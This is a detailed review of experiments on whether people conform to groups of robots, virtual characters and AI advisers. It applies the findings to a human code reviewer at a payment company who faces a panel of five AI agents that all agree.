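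In an earlier version with an easier task, only four of 52 people conformed at all, compared with 24 of 38 here. But Kyrlitsias and colleagues also used a better headset in the later version and asked participants to introduce themselves to the characters by name, so difficulty may not explain the whole increase. They describe a more controlled comparison by Midden, Ham and Baten, who varied the difficulty within one experiment and found that groups of computers and virtual characters influenced people only when the task was highly ambiguous.

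Shiomi and Hagita returned to the subject in *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect*, testing 54 people with two, four or six table-top robots. The lines people judged differed by only one to three millimetres. People followed six robots more often than two or four, with no significant difference between two and four. Everyone judged lines of the same difficulty, so difficulty cannot explain why six robots had more influence. But nobody did the task alone, so the experiment cannot show whether two or four robots had any influence.

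In Asch's experiments, three human opponents had almost as much influence as any larger number. Machines may need bigger groups. Four robots in New Zealand and three in Vollmer's experiment failed to sway adults on easy line judgments, while Elson and colleagues used seven. The payment company's panel of five falls between the group sizes that Shiomi and Hagita tested. Their result needs repeating before anyone designs a panel around it, since each group size had only about 18 participants.

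| Source | Machines | People facing them | Task | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beckner and colleagues | 4 humanoid robots | 19 | Easy and hard lines, verbs | None detected |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 3 humanoid robots | 20 adults | Easy lines | None detected |
| Vollmer and colleagues | 3 humanoid robots | 22 children | Easy lines | More errors than alone |
| Elson and colleagues | 7 robots on a screen | 119 | Easy lines | Errors on 11% of critical trials, no control group |
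| Salomons and colleagues | 3 toy robots | 15 | Matching a picture to a word | 29% switched, 6% in control group |
| Kyrlitsias and colleagues | 4 virtual characters | 38 | Hard lines | About 1.5 more errors in 6 trials |
| Shiomi and Hagita | 2, 4 or 6 small robots | 54 | Very hard lines | More with 6 than with 2 or 4 |

### Ambiguity and apparent competence

Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Beckner and colleagues included lines that were hard to judge and verbs with two accepted forms, and their robots still had no detectable influence, although the actors did. With 19 participants, they may have missed an effect. Alternatively, people may conform only when they are unsure of their own answer and believe that the group is likely to know better. A native speaker of English has little reason to trust a robot's grammar over their own, especially when the robot gives forms such as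 "runned".

In a 2018 experiment, Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese tested whether conformity depends on how well a machine suits the task. Each participant did one analytical task and one social task with a group of humans, robots or computers. Participants conformed more on the analytical task, where the type of group made little difference. On the social task, they conformed more to the more human-like groups. So people gave machines less weight on questions where a human seemed the better judge, but did not dismiss them in general.

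Reviewing payment code is an analytical task. If Hertz and Wiese's result carries over, five AI agents could influence a reviewer about as much as five human colleagues would, provided the reviewer finds the code hard to judge. In an earlier experiment, which Kyrlitsias and colleagues summarise, the same two researchers similarly found that people conformed more when the task was ambiguous, and that it made no difference whether the group consisted of humans, robots or computers.

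Adults who ignore robots on easy lines and follow them on hard ones behave roughly as Bayes' rule implies they should. Suppose a person who judges easy lines correctly 99% of the time disagrees with a panel of identical systems that are each right 70% of the time. Under the assumptions used earlier for the payment company, the panel has only about a 2% chance of being right, so the person should ignore it. Someone who is only guessing should side with the panel, which then has a 70% chance of being right. Most adults facing robots kept to this rule, whereas Asch's students departed from it when they agreed with other people about lines they could see perfectly well.

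By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can see that the retry code charges the customer twice will probably say so, but one who only suspects a fault is more likely to go along with the agents.

### Whether machines exert social pressure

Most adults resisted the robots on easy questions, so they probably felt little pressure to fit in. The "computers are social actors" hypothesis predicts the opposite. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that it needs refining, because adults may treat machines socially in some ways and still resist pressure from them to conform.

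The participants' own accounts are harder to interpret. Salomons and colleagues asked those who had seen the robots' choices whether they had ever changed their answer because of the robots, and why. In response, 69% said they thought the robots were smarter or the majority was likely to be right. Nobody mentioned peer pressure. One wrote, "I assumed I wouldn't be the lone right one". Yet on a rating scale, participants who had seen the robots' choices reported more pressure than the control group, and those who reported more pressure switched more often. People may not like to admit that they gave in to toy robots, or they may use the word "pressure" for the ordinary discomfort of finding that everyone else disagrees.

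The same laboratory tried to separate the two influences in a 2021 follow-up, *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*. Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues had 63 people play a subjective game with three robots and varied what they learned about the robots' answers. Participants who received more information about those answers conformed more, which the researchers attribute to informational influence. Participants who knew they were in the minority also conformed more, and reported more pressure, than those who did not know. The pressure they reported rose with how often they conformed. The researchers conclude that robots exert normative influence too.

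The second conclusion is less secure than the first. Learning that three others disagree is socially uncomfortable, but it is also evidence that one may be wrong, so it should sway even someone who cares only about being right. A better test would give all participants the same information about the robots' answers and vary only whether the robots learn the participants' answers.

Making the machines more lifelike has so far had little effect on people's answers. Kyrlitsias and colleagues programmed their virtual characters to look at whoever was speaking in one condition and straight ahead in the other. When the characters looked at the speaker, participants felt more strongly that the characters were in the room with them. They were also less confident of their own answers, but they conformed no more than the other participants. Kyrlitsias and colleagues think people used the characters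 as a source of information, in which case it would not matter how human the characters seemed. In their earlier experiment, telling people that humans controlled the characters made no difference either, but only four people conformed, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Moral judgments should be harder for machines to influence, because an AI system has no obvious claim to know better. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) asked students to read 20 short descriptions of mildly bad behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child over poor school grades, and to judge privately whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. The students later judged the same cases again in a virtual room, where three avatars always gave the opposite of the student's first answer. Students who believed that AI controlled the avatars changed 26% of their judgments,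 and those who believed that other people did changed 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These percentages probably overstate the avatars' influence. The avatars always contradicted the participant's first answer, so a change of mind for any reason counted as conforming. The experiment had no control group to show how often people change their minds without a group. Bocian and colleagues cite research in which moral judgments made about a week apart had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. If "good" and "bad" answers were equally common, that correlation would mean that 15% to 20% of answers changed with no group present. The AI avatars would then have changed about 6% to 11% of the judgments.

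In a separate experiment, Bocian and colleagues used three real people instead of avatars, and students changed 43% of their judgments. This fits the idea that people in the room exert more pressure than anything on a screen. But the comparison is only suggestive, because these students were Polish and answered aloud, while those in the virtual room were British and pressed a button.

### After the machines make a mistake

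In the picture game, participants found out at the end of each round whether the robots had been right. Those who had switched to the robots' card switched again in 55% of the next critical rounds if the card had been correct, and in 29% if it had been wrong. More than half of those who switched to a wrong card never followed the robots again. One participant said that the robots had seemed likely to be good at the game, but that "they were mostly wrong anyway".

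Salomons and colleagues plausibly describe this as a loss of trust, but the mistake did not make people unusually resistant to switching. Participants who had kept their own card in one critical round switched in about 25% of the next critical rounds, whether or not keeping it had been the right choice. A visible mistake therefore seems to have made those who had followed the robots about as likely to switch as everyone else. All these percentages come from about 26 switches by ten people, and some of those who never followed the robots again had only one or two chances left.

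Elson and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same pattern. Their students made 61% of their errors in the first half of the session and 39% in the second. Nobody told them which answers were right, but they could see on easy lines that the robots kept making mistakes.

A code reviewer rarely gets feedback this quickly. If the five agents and the reviewer approve a change that charges customers twice, the first complaints may arrive weeks later, and whoever fixes the fault may never mention it to the reviewer. Meanwhile, the reviewer sees the agents approve hundreds of changes that cause no trouble. The agents would keep their influence much longer than the toy robots did, even if they deserved to lose it. A company could shorten the delay by telling its reviewers about every fault the whole panel missed, although none of these experiments tested whether hearing about a mistake has the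 same effect as seeing it.

### From toy robots to professional reviewers

Professional reviewers may behave differently from these participants, many of whom were students. The experiments are better evidence of when machines influence people than of how much, because the samples were too small to give estimates precise enough for a company to plan with. In the picture game, seeing the robots' choices raised switching by 23 percentage points, but with 15 people in each group, the true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 38 points. If the payment reviewer spots 75% of faulty changes but then yields to the agents on 9% of those, the final catch rate would be 68%. If the reviewer yields on 38%, it would be 46%.

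The researchers probably underestimated the influence of a good AI panel because of the robots they used. A participant who spends half an hour with a toy snowman that has no record of success has little reason to defer to it, but a reviewer may have worked with the same agents for months and watched them find real faults. In the line experiments that copied Asch's design, the robots were also scripted to be wrong on 12 of 18 trials, whereas the nine language models in Kohli's test were right on 91% of their unanimous answers. A reviewer used to that accuracy has much more reason to give way, including when the panel is wrong.

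Other differences could make professionals harder to influence. They know their subject, they can run a test instead of relying on a first impression, and they may be held responsible for a fault they let through. A student who agrees with a robot about the length of a line has no such responsibility. But responsibility can also make reviewers easier to influence, if they worry about having to explain a delay.

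The picture game also made participants commit to a first choice, which probably reduced yielding, as it did in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment. Salomons and colleagues kept the robots silent during the critical rounds so that nothing they said could persuade participants. This helped to isolate the effect of agreement, but an AI agent that approves a change to payment software usually explains why. If all five agents say the retry code is safe because the bank rejects duplicate charges, the reviewer has to judge an argument as well as a vote, and the argument may sound convincing even if the bank doesn't reject them.

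## Experiments with panels of language-model agents

Since 2024, several research groups have tested how people respond when a few AI agents explain their answers and agree with one another but not with the person.

Tsuchiya and Baba, whose accuracy figures were used earlier to calculate the odds that a panel is right, ran the experiment closest to the situation of the payment company's reviewer. They recruited 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each of them 50 cases of one kind. Participants predicted either a stranger's income from a short profile, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Every case had a known outcome, so the researchers could tell who was right.

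Participants first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 6. They then read the advice of one, three or five AI advisers, one at a time, and picked out the profile features each adviser had relied on. Finally, they gave a final answer and rated their confidence again.

The advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple program that reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o turned each tree's main reasons into ordinary sentences. People with five advisers had more advice than people with one, but no adviser was more accurate than another, because every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

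### Unanimous and split panels

The number of advisers made little difference on average. On the income task, for example, people with one, three and five advisers had self-reliance rates of 49%, 38% and 51%, differences that could easily be due to chance. Whether the advisers agreed with one another mattered much more. The table shows how often people who disagreed with most of their advisers switched to the majority's answer, and how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

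| Advisers in the majority | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating | Kept correct answer: income | Kept correct answer: reoffending | Kept correct answer: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| 3 of 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 28% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% | 20% | 58% | 44% |
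| 4 of 5 | 74% | 38% | 42% | 51% | 50% | 62% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 21% | 28% | 68% | 84% | 67% |

With three advisers, people kept between 21% and 42% of their correct answers when the panel was unanimously wrong, and between 60% and 75% when it was split. If the payment reviewer spots 75% of faulty changes and then yields as often as these participants did, the reviewer would stop only 16% to 32% of the faulty changes that all three agents approved. The real figure may well be higher, because a code reviewer can run a test, while the participants had no way to check a stranger's income.

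The average over all cases hides the effect of agreement because larger panels are unanimous less often. When all the advisers agreed, three advisers produced 20 to 30 percentage points more switching than one, and five produced only 2 to 11 points more than three. Asch found a similar pattern with human opponents.

People also seemed to respond more to the share of advisers in the majority than to the majority's margin. If advisers are independent and equally accurate, each dissenting vote cancels one vote on the other side. A four-to-one majority is then worth as much as three advisers who all agree, and a three-to-two majority as much as a single adviser. Yet people switched less often for four out of five than for three out of three, and less often for three out of five than for one adviser alone. People may give disagreement on a panel more weight than it deserves. Or the advisers may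 have split mostly on cases where they were less accurate, in which case people were right to give a narrow majority little weight.

That second possibility points to the experiment's main weakness, which is that Tsuchiya and Baba did not decide at random which cases would have a unanimous panel. They showed people the trees' actual predictions, so the unanimous and split panels came with different cases. For example, most of the trees will probably agree that a manager with a doctorate earns more than $50,000. If this manager earns less, a participant who first gave the correct answer may have had little reason for it, and a single adviser might have been enough to change their mind. The gap between unanimous and split panels therefore probably overstates the effect of agreement itself. But Asch did control the group's answers and still found that unanimity mattered, so agreement probably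 accounts for some of the gap.

### Whether people yielded at the right times

Giving way to a unanimous panel often made people more accurate. Their accuracy rose on the reoffending and dating tasks after seeing three advisers agree, but it did not change on the income task, where they had already done well on cases where the advisers agreed. When people's first answer was wrong and three unanimous advisers were right, they corrected themselves 90% of the time on income, 54% on reoffending and 59% on dating. With a split panel, the rates were 46%, 31% and 37%.

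But people were poor at telling a wrong unanimous panel from a right one. On the reoffending task, those who disagreed with three unanimous advisers kept their own answer 42% of the time when the advisers were wrong and 46% of the time when they were right. On the dating task, the figures were 32% and 41%. People held out more often against a wrong panel only on the income task, and even there they did so just 21% of the time, compared with 10% against a right one. Unanimity made people more willing to yield but no better at choosing when to do so. Yielding more readily makes sense for someone who is right 64% of the time, but it makes an overseer more likely to accept the errors that all the agents share.

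Unanimous panels also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 6, confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points after three advisers agreed and fell by about 0.2 after they split. With five advisers, it rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when all agreed and hardly changed when one dissented. After a three-to-two split, it fell by 0.6 points on income and 0.4 on reoffending, with no clear change on dating. In many of these cases, the participant had agreed with the advisers from the start. So a reviewer who has missed the double charge and then sees five approvals will probably become more confident that the change is sound. The self-reliance rate does not measure this effect, because it counts only cases in which the person's first answer was correct.

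### One dissenter among five

Asch's students made far fewer errors when a partner broke the group's unanimity. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenting AI also eases the pressure to conform, but their figures only partly support this. When one of five advisers dissented, people switched to the majority significantly less often on the reoffending task (38%, down from 67%) and the dating task (42%, down from 65%). The drop on the income task, from 88% to 74%, was not significant.

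The main reason to want a dissenter is that it might help people keep their correct answers when the majority is wrong. People kept more of them on the income and dating tasks and slightly fewer on the reoffending task, but none of these changes was significant. On the reoffending task, the dissenter also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right. They corrected only 35% of their own mistakes when four of the five advisers were right, compared with 68% when all five were.

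The self-reliance figures for five advisers are based on very few people. To count towards the unanimous figure, someone had to be right at first on a case that all five advisers got wrong. On the dating task, the average was 44%, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. Since each person's rate must lie between 0% and 100%, rates can vary that much only in a group of nine or fewer, so at most nine of the 32 people in that condition contributed. By the same reasoning, at most ten of 27 people contributed to the 50% figure for one dissenter on the reoffending task. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm from the dissenter.

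A dissenting agent had a clearer effect in a different kind of experiment. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, randomly assigned 480 people to four conditions of 120. One AI agent tried to persuade each participant to eat more healthily, and in three of the conditions it also tried to persuade a second agent, which raised doubts at first. People's attitudes changed more when the second agent gave in halfway through the conversation than when it never gave in. The change was greatest when the participant had chatted with the second agent beforehand, so a friendly relationship may have contributed. However, the experiment concerned people's willingness to change their habits, and does not show whether an AI dissenter would help anyone spot a mistake.

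### Agents in a group conversation

A panel of agents can also talk with the person instead of giving separate pieces of advice. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss two questions with one, three or five agents, which had human names and cartoon faces. The questions were whether self-driving cars belong on public roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. The agents agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other.

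The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in every condition, so three or five agents divided up what a single agent would otherwise have said. This avoids a problem in Tsuchiya and Baba's design, where each additional adviser also brought another explanation. Someone who gave way to five unanimous advisers in that study had read five explanations for the same answer, and may have been persuaded by the explanations rather than by the advisers' agreement.

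When the agents disagreed with participants, people who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did. The number of agents affected answers to the question about video games but not the one about cars. When the agents agreed with participants, larger groups did not move opinions significantly further in the agents' direction.

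Song and colleagues suggest that five agents provoked reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. They did not measure reactance, and with only about 30 people in each condition, the difference between three agents and five could be due to chance. The experiment provides weaker evidence for a most persuasive number of agents than for the claim that a group can sometimes move opinions further than one agent making the same arguments.

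People did report more social pressure from larger groups. Their average rating of statements such as "I felt like I had to agree" rose from 3.1 out of 7 with one agent to 3.8 with five on the question about cars, and from 2.9 to 3.7 on the question about games. When the researchers asked an open-ended question about pressure, 3% of people with one agent said they had felt some, compared with 12% with three and 20% with five.

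Participants' ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly between one, three and five agents. The opposing arguments also did not strike more people as accurate and convincing when more agents presented them. Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative influence but do not exert informational influence the way groups of people do. They suggest that people see the agents as one system repeating itself, so additional agents would add pressure but no evidence. People would have good reason to see them this way, because language models often make the same mistakes.

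Tsuchiya and Baba disagree, and present their own results as a counterexample. They argue that people took agreement among the AI advisers as a sign that the advisers were right, as they might with a group of human experts. Which view is correct matters to the payment company. Telling reviewers how often the agents make the same mistakes should help if reviewers defer to the agents because they see agreement as evidence, but would do little if they defer to avoid standing out.

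### Opinions and facts

One possible explanation is that the two experiments used different kinds of task. One was about whether self-driving cars belong on the road, which is a matter of opinion, so agreement cannot show that an answer is correct. The other was about predicting someone's income, where answers are right or wrong and agreement can be evidence. If this explains the dispute, we would expect people to treat agreement as evidence on factual questions, but on questions of opinion to experience it mainly as social pressure.

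Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, had 127 British and American adults each talk with three GPT-4o agents about one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one opinion, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants marked their view on a slider from −50 to +50 before the conversation and after each of its four rounds.

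For 41 people, all three agents argued against their view throughout. For another 43, one agent argued against their view and two supported it. For the remaining 43, one agent opposed their view and two supported it at first, but one supporter switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

The results for factual statements partly fit the explanation. In Lee and Lee's statistical model, people's views on these statements moved by about 31 points on average when all three agents opposed them, 24 when one did, and 18 when dissent spread. The difference between three opponents and one was significant in the last two rounds. On matters of opinion, people's views moved by about 11 points in all three conditions.

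However, those averages count movement in either direction, so someone who becomes more certain that koalas are bears counts as much as someone who starts to doubt it. People moved about 12 points towards the opposing view when all three agents opposed them and about 13 when only one did, and Lee and Lee found no reliable difference between any of the conditions. Unanimous opposition made people's views move further without moving them more consistently towards the agents.

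On the factual statement, 46% of people changed sides when all three agents opposed them, compared with 26% for a lone dissenter and 37% for spreading dissent. These differences are consistent with an effect of unanimity, but they were not significant with about 40 people in each condition. On the opinion question, between 9% and 12% changed sides in every condition.

The experiment also happens to show how much chance can affect these results. The people who met a lone dissenter and those who met spreading dissent had exactly the same experience before the third round. Yet by the same model's estimates, their views on the factual statement had moved by about 19 points in one condition and 11 in the other after the first round. Only chance can explain that eight-point gap, which is slightly larger than the average gap between facing three opponents and facing one.

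The experiment cannot show whether the people who did move towards the agents gave up correct answers, because Lee and Lee measured movement from a person's first view, whether or not that view was correct. Someone who thinks koalas are bears, for example, should change their mind when three agents object. These figures therefore cannot be used in place of the self-reliance rate.

The results for opinions do not fit the explanation that matters of opinion bring out social pressure from AI groups. People shifted their opinions no further when all three agents opposed them than when one did, and they were no more likely to say that pressure had made them answer against their true belief. They reported such pressure slightly more often on factual statements than on opinions, the reverse of what the explanation predicts.

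The type of task may therefore help explain why Tsuchiya and Baba's participants treated agreement as evidence, but it does not explain why Song and colleagues' participants felt pressure.

### Evidence or social pressure

Some of that pressure came from the design of the conversation. A host agent ran the discussion and pointed out when the other agents agreed, and the agents praised one another's arguments. One participant recalled a remark like "Bella, Cody and Nathan all agree" and said it had made them feel like an outsider for a moment. Another felt that the host had deliberately shown them to be the odd one out. A review tool might have a similar effect if it displays "5 of 5 agents approve" above the reviewer's own button, but might not if it shows five separate reports.

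Age may have contributed too. People who talked with five agents averaged 32 years old, compared with 38 or 39 in the other conditions, and younger people in the five-agent condition tended to report more pressure. The ratings also rose with the number of agents when the agents took the participant's side. Those participants had no opposing view to give up, so the questions probably measured a general sense of being in a group as well as pressure to conform.

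The finding of no informational influence is weaker still, because of how Song and colleagues measured it. One statement was "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)", and the other was that the agents had persuaded the participant to accept their opinion. Someone who gave in to pressure could honestly agree with the first. Neither statement is about whether participants took the agents' agreement as evidence that the agents were right. Since everyone heard the same arguments, similar scores may mean only that participants found them about equally persuasive.

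Tsuchiya and Baba's evidence on this point is also incomplete. They checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent than themselves, switched to the majority more often. Of the 18 correlations they calculated for panels of different sizes, three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the three linked switching to felt pressure, and the other two linked it to perceived intelligence. Participants also gave both kinds of reason in their comments. One wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another felt obliged to go along once the advisers had formed a majority.

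They also argue that people did more than count votes, because accuracy did not keep rising as panels grew. But people who count votes are treating agreement as evidence, which is informational influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. Accuracy would also stop rising if people counted badly, and the low rate of switching for three-to-two majorities suggests that some did.

Two results are more telling, because social pressure should have appeared in them and did not. Tsuchiya and Baba asked all participants to rate the pressure they had felt from the AI on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was between 1.1 and 1.6 in every condition and did not rise consistently with the number of advisers. In a second experiment, they gave three advisers photographs of human faces, names and a conversational style, and compared 88 new participants with those who had seen plain advisers. The new participants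 found their advisers more human, but did not rely on them more or feel more pressure on average.

For tasks like code review, where agents report separately and there is a right answer, the evidence therefore favours informational influence as the explanation for conformity. People may feel real social pressure when agents talk with them as a group and point out that they are alone in disagreeing, but this pressure seems to depend more on the design of the conversation than on the number of agents.

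Whether people see the agents as independent probably also matters. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same 127 participants, reports that participants often suspected coordination when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and that some became firmer in their original view. Some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and gave more credit to the dissenter. The paper also states that agreement among the agents drove rapid changes of opinion, a stronger claim than the results on direction support.

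However, varied wording is a poor guide to whether agents are independent. Five agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake and explain it in five different ways. A reviewer who relies on how varied the reports sound could trust the panel most when its agents have only reworded the same answer.

### Spoken and written answers

Researchers can also separate the two kinds of influence by comparing what people say in front of a group with what they write down privately. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) did this at the Russian bank Sberbank in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, using moral dilemmas. The 165 participants rated how acceptable it was, for example, to push a man off a bridge to save five others. Some answered on a video call with six confederates. Others heard a single AI's answers, either all with brief reasons or all without, and a control group answered with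 no outside influence. The AI was actually a set of recordings played by a researcher. In 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the confederates' or the AI's answers went against the control group's.

The researchers report that an AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as six humans did, and that an AI that gave no reasons influenced them less. They base this on an index that they do not define clearly. It measures how far a participant's ratings were from "predicted" answers, and a low score is supposed to mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the six humans, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none.

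According to the method description, the predicted answers came from the control group. If so, the index is reversed. Suppose people in the control group rate an action 2 out of 5, and the AI rates it 4. A participant who ignores the AI and answers 2 scores 0, which the researchers would count as complete conformity, while one who copies the AI scores 2 and appears independent. If the index is reversed, the AI that gave no reasons had the most influence and the six humans had the least.

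The conclusion would hold if the predicted answers were the scripted ones, which the researchers designed to oppose the control group's. They also describe a simpler measure, the share of critical dilemmas on which a participant gave the scripted answer, but report no results for it. Without those results, the comparison between the AI and the six humans is not usable evidence in either direction.

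Another result does not depend on the index. Participants said each answer aloud and then wrote an answer on an individual form. The two answers differed 56% of the time in the human group, 2.6% of the time for people who heard the AI with reasons, and 0.8% of the time for those who heard it without them. The frequent mismatch in the human group fits normative influence. People who heard the AI almost always wrote what they had said, so whatever influence it had did not come from a wish to save face in front of it.

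The study compared six humans with one AI, so it cannot show whether six AI agents would have made people say things they did not believe. Venerina and colleagues suggest that the AI's reasons may have changed people's moral views in a lasting way, but they did not retest anyone. People who ignored the AI would also be expected to give matching spoken and written answers.

One participant to whom the AI gave no reasons explained the difference in an interview: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." The reviewer's manager at the payment company might also judge the reviewer.

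## Experiments with teams that mix people and AI

Reviewers rarely work only with machines. At the payment company, a second engineer may look at the same change to the retry code, and may approve it as the agents did or share the reviewer's doubt. This colleague could matter only as one more vote. But a colleague who agrees with the agents might influence the reviewer more than another agent would, because a human endorsement makes the verdict more credible or makes disagreeing more awkward. A colleague who shares the reviewer's doubt would be an ally, and in Asch's experiments having an ally cut errors to a quarter of their usual rate.

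In the experiments so far, the side another adviser takes matters a good deal. Whether that adviser is a person or a machine seems to matter much less, at least on questions with a right answer.

### What a human opinion is worth next to an AI's

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison. In the first experiment, 60 American adults from an online marketplace for small paid tasks played an assistant physician and decided whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. A nurse told them one symptom, which pointed to the right disease two times in three. The medical record also contained diagnoses from one, two or three clinicians, some human and some AI. The researchers told participants that each clinician had independent information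 and was also right two times in three.

Participants chose a diagnosis and stated how likely it was to be correct. They earned 2 pence for each correct diagnosis and another 3 pence if their stated confidence was close to the true probability. Everyone saw the same 52 cases in random order, so differences between the teams cannot be due to different people judging them.

Because every piece of evidence was equally good, the true probability depended only on how many pieces pointed each way. Each piece doubled the odds of the disease it pointed to. If the symptom and one clinician pointed to appendicitis and two clinicians pointed to diverticulitis, the odds were even. A disease with one more piece of evidence than the other was 67% likely, with two more it was 80% likely, and with three more it was 89% likely.

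Participants followed the evidence fairly well, but they gave slightly more weight to human clinicians than to AI ones. When one human agreed with the symptom and two AIs disagreed, participants kept to the symptom 69% of the time. When one AI agreed and two humans disagreed, they kept to it 57% of the time. With one clinician on each side, they kept to it 87% of the time when the human agreed with the symptom and 81% when the AI did. When two clinicians agreed with the symptom and nobody disagreed, it made no difference whether they were human or AI.

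Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight participants gave each kind of evidence, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. Participants gave the symptom a weight of 1.41, a human diagnosis 1.00 and an AI diagnosis 0.87. This means they treated the symptom as if it were right 73% of the time, a human diagnosis 67% and an AI diagnosis 65%. All three were actually right 67% of the time.

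The table below uses these weights to compare an extra vote, a human endorser and a human ally. Its middle column gives the confidence the weights imply in the symptom's diagnosis.

| Clinicians' diagnoses | Confidence implied by the weights | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 AIs disagree with the symptom | 44% | 33% |
| 2 AIs disagree, 1 AI agrees | 59% | 50% |
| 2 AIs disagree, 1 human agrees | 61% | 50% |
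| 3 AIs disagree | 30% | 20% |
| 2 AIs and 1 human disagree | 28% | 20% |

An AI ally raises confidence by 15 percentage points and a human ally by 17. An extra AI opponent lowers it by 14 points and a human opponent by 16. A human therefore shifts confidence about two points more than an AI does in either direction. People also yielded too little, since they trusted the symptom more than they should have in every row.

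However, this calculation gives each vote a fixed weight, so an ally counts the same whether or not the other advisers are unanimous. It therefore could not detect the effect that made allies so powerful in Asch's experiments, where the first ally seemed to do more than cancel one opposing vote.

Zhong and colleagues describe the extra weight participants gave to human advice as normative influence, because the human and AI clinicians were equally accurate. They use the term much more loosely than Deutsch and Gerard did, since the clinicians were fictional, never learned the participant's answer, and could not approve or disapprove of it. Participants may instead have doubted that the AIs were as accurate as the instructions stated. Or they may have seen several AIs as one system, a possibility Zhong and colleagues raise.

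People sometimes give AI opinions slightly more weight than human ones. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026), 354 Korean adults made judgments such as how many blue shapes a picture contained or what the person in a photo was like. They then saw four opinions, the same for everyone, and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly attributed the opinions either to people with common Korean names or to well-known AI services. Participants moved slightly further towards the opinions when told they came from AI. The difference was clearest for counting shapes, where people would expect a machine to do well, but it was not reliably larger there than on other tasks.

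The two results are compatible if people follow whichever source they expect to be more accurate. Lee and colleagues let participants judge the sources' credibility, whereas Zhong and colleagues stated that both sources were equally good. *Asch and AI*, a master's thesis by Heim (2020), found less conformity to AI than to human confederates on Asch's line task in virtual reality. Expectations could also explain this result, since most people have no reason to think a machine is better than they are at comparing lines.

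In *Mixing It Up*, Hertz, Shaw and colleagues (2019) assigned each participant to one of five groups with different proportions of humans and computers, and gave everyone a social task and an analytical one. People conformed more on the social task as the number of humans in the group rose. They conformed more overall on the analytical task than on the social one, but the number of humans had no detectable effect on the analytical task.

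Hertz and Wiese found a similar pattern in unmixed groups, so whether a colleague is human may matter less when a reviewer is checking for a double charge than when judging whether customers would find a late fee unfair.

*Hard to Resist Quicker Decisions* (Lei, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of groups that mixed people and robots. People conformed more when the others answered quickly. Speed had a larger effect when the fast answers came from humans, apparently because people took a quick human answer as a sign of confidence. This could mislead a code reviewer, since a colleague who approves a change within a minute may seem sure of it without having read it.

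### When the majority is less accurate

In a second experiment, Zhong and colleagues showed 50 new participants 72 cases in which three clinicians of one kind disagreed with one clinician of the other kind. A bar chart showed each clinician's accuracy. In some cases each of the three was more accurate than the one, and in others each was less accurate.

Participants followed the majority about 75% of the time when its members were more accurate, and about 32% when they were less accurate. It made almost no difference whether the majority was human or AI. People therefore considered accuracy as well as the number of votes, and often followed the lone adviser. This was sometimes the right choice, because three independent clinicians who are each right 55% of the time together provide slightly weaker evidence than one who is right 70% of the time.

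But participants used the accuracy figures crudely. They chose the likelier diagnosis in 68% of cases both when it was 56% likely to be correct and when it was 99% likely. The estimated weights were only 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 each for human and AI advice. In one case, three AIs with 65% accuracy disagreed with a human and a symptom that were each 55% accurate. The AIs' diagnosis was 81% likely to be correct, but the weights imply that a typical participant would have put it at about 59%.

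The preference for human advice disappeared in this experiment. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the charts drew attention to accuracy and away from who was giving the advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The sample of 50 could also easily have missed such a preference. In the first experiment, participants gave AI advice 13% less weight than human advice, and the same proportional gap here would be only 0.04.

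### A colleague who agrees or disagrees with the AI

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) examined what happened when real people's opinions agreed or disagreed with an AI system's. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of them. Some participants also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers.

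In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 428 people to see no such opinions, or to see opinions from workers who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of reviews. The statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted gives these rates of following the AI, for a typical participant and review:

| Other worker's opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
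|---|---|---|
| None shown | 87% | 79% |
| Agreed with the AI | 83–84% | 64–71% |
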